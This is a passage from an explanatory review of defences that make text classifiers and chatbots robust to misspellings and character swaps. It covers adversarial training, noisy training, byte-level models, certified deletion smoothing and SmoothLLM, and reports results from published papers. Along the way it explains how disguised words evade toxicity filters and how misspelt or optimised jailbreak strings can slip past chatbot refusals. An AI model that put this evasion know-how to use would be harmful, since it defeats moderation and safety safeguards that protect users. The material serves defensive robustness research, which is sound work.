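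In adversarial training, a program attacks the model, adds the misspelled texts that fooled it to the training data with their correct labels, and trains the model further, often repeating the process. This targets only the weak spots that the attack finds. In the film-review tests by Pruthi and colleagues, it recovered only about five of the 26 percentage points of accuracy that BERT lost to a single swap. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Eger and Benz and by Morris and colleagues as showing that adversarial training usually works well against the attack used in training but less well against others.

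Tokenizer randomisation changes how the tokenizer splits words without changing their spelling. BPE-dropout, the version for byte-pair encoding, skips some merges at random during training, so the same word is split in different ways. In the earlier example, the tokenizer began "lower" by joining "l" and "o". If it skips that merge, "lower" becomes "l", "o", "w" and "er". The misspelling "lwoer" produces the same four tokens, but with "o" and "w" reversed. BPE-dropout therefore trains the model on the small tokens that a swap produces, but always in the correct order.

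The splitting of words into unfamiliar pieces may be the less important part of the problem. Zhuo and colleagues found that language models could read correctly spelt words split this way with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas scrambled letters did much more harm.

### Whether the training carries over to other errors

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation models on text with one kind of error and tested them on text with other kinds. The table gives their results for a French-to-English model that builds each word's vector from its characters. The results are BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

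| Errors in the training text | Correct text | One swap per word | Inner letters shuffled | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| One swap per word | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
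| A mix of the previous three | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on swaps let the model translate swapped text as well as the original model translated correct text. But it lowered the score on keyboard slips from 8.26 to 4.85 and did not help with human errors. Training on keyboard slips had almost no effect on how well the model handled swaps. The model trained on a mix of errors had the highest average score, though it was not the best on any single kind.

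Training on words with all their letters shuffled also prepared the model for swaps, a mild form of shuffling. To see why, Belinkov and Bisk examined the network's filters, which each combine six neighbouring characters. After training on shuffled text, a filter gave all six positions nearly the same weight, so the network had learned to ignore letter order. Ignoring letter order can also work for words that never appeared in the training data.

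The same paper also presents a model that ignores letter order by design, because it averages the vectors of a word's characters. It scored 34.26 on both correct and shuffled French. The model trained on shuffled text scored more than 39 on both, so training on shuffled text worked better in this test than designing the model to ignore letter order.

Models have a harder time learning a general rule from groups of letters or word pieces. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, point out that the same swap changes different groups of letters in different words, so fastText's vectors change in no consistent pattern. Learning from "stuipd" may not help the model with "idoit".

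The human errors in the French test came from corrections to Wikipedia articles. Belinkov and Bisk inserted them automatically wherever a listed word appeared, which is why Sperduti and Moreo call such errors "hybrid" rather than natural. In a sample of about 40 errors from a similar German list, 34% were phonetic and 32% were omitted letters. Swaps were among the remaining third. Training on swaps could therefore help against people who swap letters on purpose but do little for ordinary misspellings.

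Training on a broader mix of artificial errors gives some robustness to human errors. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on four kinds of random error recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to human errors. The same training made no significant difference on a separate collection of noisy text from the internet.

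These results are for small translation models that predate large language models. Sperduti and Moreo note that few new methods against misspellings have appeared since then, and think the likely reason is the cost of experiments with large models.

### What noisy training does for a toxicity filter

Kurita and colleagues tested this kind of training on toxic comments. Without querying the filter, their attack uses a public collection of labelled comments to list 50,000 words associated with toxicity, then disguises every listed word in a new comment by scrambling its inner letters, inserting look-alike characters or replacing it with a similarly spelt word.

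They compared BERT with a denoising autoencoder, a model trained to restore damaged words from their characters and context. The autoencoder gives the classifier its internal vectors, which should be similar for "stuipd" and "stupid", rather than corrected text. It was trained on damaged words of all kinds, so it didn't depend on guessing which words an attacker would misspell.

The table gives results for disguised Wikipedia comments. The last column is calculated from the other scores that Kurita and colleagues report.

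| Classifier | Trained on disguised comments | Toxic comments caught | Flagged comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 60.8% | 59% |
| BERT | Yes | 69.7% | 51% |
| Denoising autoencoder | No | 64.2% | 58% |
| Denoising autoencoder | Yes | 70.6% | 52% |

BERT caught 91.4% of the toxic comments before the attack, so the extra training recovered less than a third of the loss. It also increased the share of wrong flags, and a site could have caught more comments just by lowering the threshold. The training worked better on tweets, where BERT's detection rate rose from 31.3% to 52.9% and the share of correct flags fell only from about 78% to 74%.

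After training on comments with disguised words and added harmless phrases, BERT caught 90.4% of unaltered toxic Wikipedia comments, only one percentage point less than before. None of these figures is for character swaps alone.

### Models that read characters or bytes

A swap doesn't break up the tokens of a model that reads characters or bytes. But if nearly all its training text was spelt correctly, the model has had few examples from which to learn to treat the swapped and normal orders alike.

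Belinkov and Bisk found that character-level models failed almost as badly as one that used word pieces. On German text with one swap in each longer word, a fully character-level model fell from 29.97 to 5.68 BLEU, and one with byte-pair encoding fell from 34.22 to 3.39. Kurita and colleagues also concluded that character-level networks need explicit training on errors, but their own evidence for this is weak. Under an attack that also added harmless phrases, a character-based model without such training lost 36% of its detection rate, compared with 33% for the denoising autoencoder.

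*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Jigsaw's newer Perspective model, a byte-level design that forms its own word pieces from the input. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and takes a weighted average of their vectors. The weights depend on the text, so a misspelling doesn't force the model into a fixed split. The model then merges neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence.

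Lees and colleagues tested the new Perspective's byte-level model by replacing up to half of the letters in English comments with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and sometimes removing vowels. All the models did worse as the share of altered letters grew, but the byte-level model did best at every level. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, it returned to its original score on unaltered text, while a model using word pieces stayed 2.1 points below its own. The test contained no swaps, so it doesn't show whether the new Perspective would recognise "stuipd", which fooled the 2017 version.

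Jigsaw also didn't use the new model for English at first. It launched the model in December 2021 for ten added languages and left the existing ones unchanged, planning to move them later. A test of Perspective on English from around that time may therefore reflect the older system.

Newer comparisons show no clear advantage for byte-level models. Character-level models handled errors better in *KOMBO*'s Korean tests, but the byte-level model did slightly worse than average in the English tests by Altıntaş and colleagues.

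Byte-level models also process longer sequences, because "stupid" is six bytes but may be a single token. Lees and colleagues made their model practical by shortening the sequence and removing the part of the network that generates text. Together, these changes raised its training speed from 18.3 to 32.9 steps a second.

### Taking a vote over altered copies

Randomised smoothing makes many altered copies of a message, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a proof guarantees that no small edit to the message can change the result.

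*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) alters the copies only by deleting parts of them at random. If an email has 230 words and the program deletes each word with a probability of 90%, each copy keeps about 23 words, in their original order. The developers train the classifier on texts shortened the same way, because an ordinary classifier does badly on such fragments.

The guarantee works because any given word is missing from most copies. Suppose 95% of the copies of the original email get the label "spam", and the spammer then misspells one word. That word is missing from 90% of the copies, so the misspelling doesn't change them. At worst, the other 10% all change from "spam" to "not spam", so the share labeled "spam" can't fall below 85%.

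If the spammer misspells *r* words, the share of copies that contain none of them is 0.9*ʳ*.

| Words misspelt | Copies with no misspelt word | Lowest possible share for "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.1% |

"Spam" keeps its majority with up to five misspelt words, so the certified radius is 5. In general, if *p* is the probability of deletion and *μ* is the winning label's share of the vote, the radius is

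*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *μ*) / log *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, which rounds down to 5. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers inserted and deleted words, and any mixture of the three edits.

The program can't test every possible copy, so it estimates *μ* from a sample and uses the low end of the margin of error. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence, often 95%. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with.

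### How a swap counts

A program that deletes whole words counts a misspelt word as one edit, however its letters were changed. If the program deletes single characters instead, a swap counts as two Levenshtein edits, so a radius of 5 edits seems to cover only two swaps.

The proof in fact shows that a swap uses up no more of the margin than a single substitution does. "Stupid" and "stuipd" both become "stupd" when a copy loses the "i", so the copies match whenever that one letter is missing. With the numbers above, the vote would survive five swaps in separate places.

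### Radius and accuracy in practice

CERT-ED extends the method to classifiers with more than two labels. Huang and colleagues tested it on five collections of English text, deleting 80% to 95% of the words.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories by topic | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
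| Film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Emails (spam or not) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

With a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 6. The median email reached that limit, so the vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the emails. Spam has many telltale words, and a few random ones are usually enough to identify it. Film reviews lost more accuracy, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can reverse their meaning.

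A higher deletion rate allows a larger radius but leaves less text to classify. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate for longer texts. If it keeps about 23 words of every long email, it deletes 90% of a 230-word email and 95% of a 460-word one. The largest possible radius then rises from 6 misspelt words to 13. Across four text collections, AdaptDel and a tuned version of it raised the average radius by more than 50%, and accuracy on unaltered text was at most 2% lower than with earlier smoothing methods.

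Random deletion is much less suited to short insults. When each word has a 90% chance of being deleted, about 73% of the copies of "you are stupid" are empty, so the result depends mostly on how the classifier labels a blank message.

A radius of one word means that changing any one word can't alter the label. A filter that flags "you are stupid" with that guarantee must also flag "you are kind", whatever its deletion rate. Huang and colleagues make the same point in *RS-Del* with "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". Sorting a word's inner letters avoids the problem because it treats "stuipd" and "stupid" as the same word but keeps "kind" separate.

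A filter can use a threshold other than a simple majority, though. Huang and colleagues also used *RS-Del* to detect malicious software, where attackers want harmful files to look harmless but seldom the reverse. When they deleted 99.5% of each file's bytes, the median radius was 137 bytes. Changing the share of votes needed to call a file malicious raised the median radius to as much as 582 bytes for malicious files, with no loss of accuracy. A spam filter could adjust its threshold in the same way, but it would still need evidence spread over many words.

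*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes a different method that calculates a radius in a single run of the classifier. It criticises *RS-Del* for losing a lot of accuracy on unaltered text. Huang and colleagues reply in *AdaptDel* that the single-run method works only for one type of network, and that it is much less accurate and gives much weaker guarantees than smoothing.

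### Why SmoothLLM doesn't stop swaps

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies a similar vote to chatbots. The program makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends them all to the language model. A separate judge decides whether each response complies with a harmful request. The program returns a response that matches the majority verdict.

One of its methods for changing a prompt, called "swap", replaces characters with random ones rather than exchanging neighbouring characters. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes the same step as swapping selected characters with a random sample from the alphabet.

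SmoothLLM targets strings that a program has optimised, character by character, to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Such strings often look like gibberish and stop working after a few changes. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the string are changed.

Suppose a string has 100 characters and *k* is 5. If the program replaces each character with 10% probability, it changes at least five characters in about 98% of the copies, so the attack almost always loses the vote. In the original tests, attack success fell by at least half at nearly all levels of random change.

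A misspelt request doesn't depend on exact characters. If a model can read "bkae" as "bake", it can often still read the sentence after random smoothing changes a few more letters. Smoothing also doesn't put the swapped letters back in order. If misspelling had made the model less likely to refuse, there is no obvious reason why more misspellings would make it refuse again.

Defences without a proof also tend to do worse against attacks designed to beat them. Huang and colleagues note in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted for a 2018 conference months before it took place.

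The random changes also garble ordinary users' requests. At a rate of 10%, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of losing at least one letter. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that such changes can stop a model from understanding normal requests.

### Cost, accuracy and coverage

The methods differ most in how much work they add for each message.

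| Defence | Extra work per message | Effect on correctly spelt text | Protection against swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random errors | None | Usually a small loss | Good if the training included swaps or shuffled letters, but no guarantee |
| Adversarial training | None | Usually a small loss | Depends on the attack used in training |
| BPE-dropout | None | Depends on the dropout rate | Practice with small pieces, but not with the wrong order |
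| Byte-level model | Longer sequences | Close to word-piece models | Still needs training on errors |
| Deletion smoothing | 1,000 runs, or 5,000 with a guarantee | Loss of 0.2 to 5.2 points | Guaranteed within the radius, but unsuitable for short insults |
| SmoothLLM | Several runs of a language model | Can make requests unreadable | Little reason to expect any |

The number of model runs alone would rule out smoothing for many sites. Lees and colleagues report that a small version of their model can handle 1,000 requests a second on one specialised chip. With 1,000 copies of each message, it would handle roughly one message a second, or one every five seconds with a guarantee. The real figures would be somewhat better because the copies are shorter, but a busy comment section would still need many more chips.
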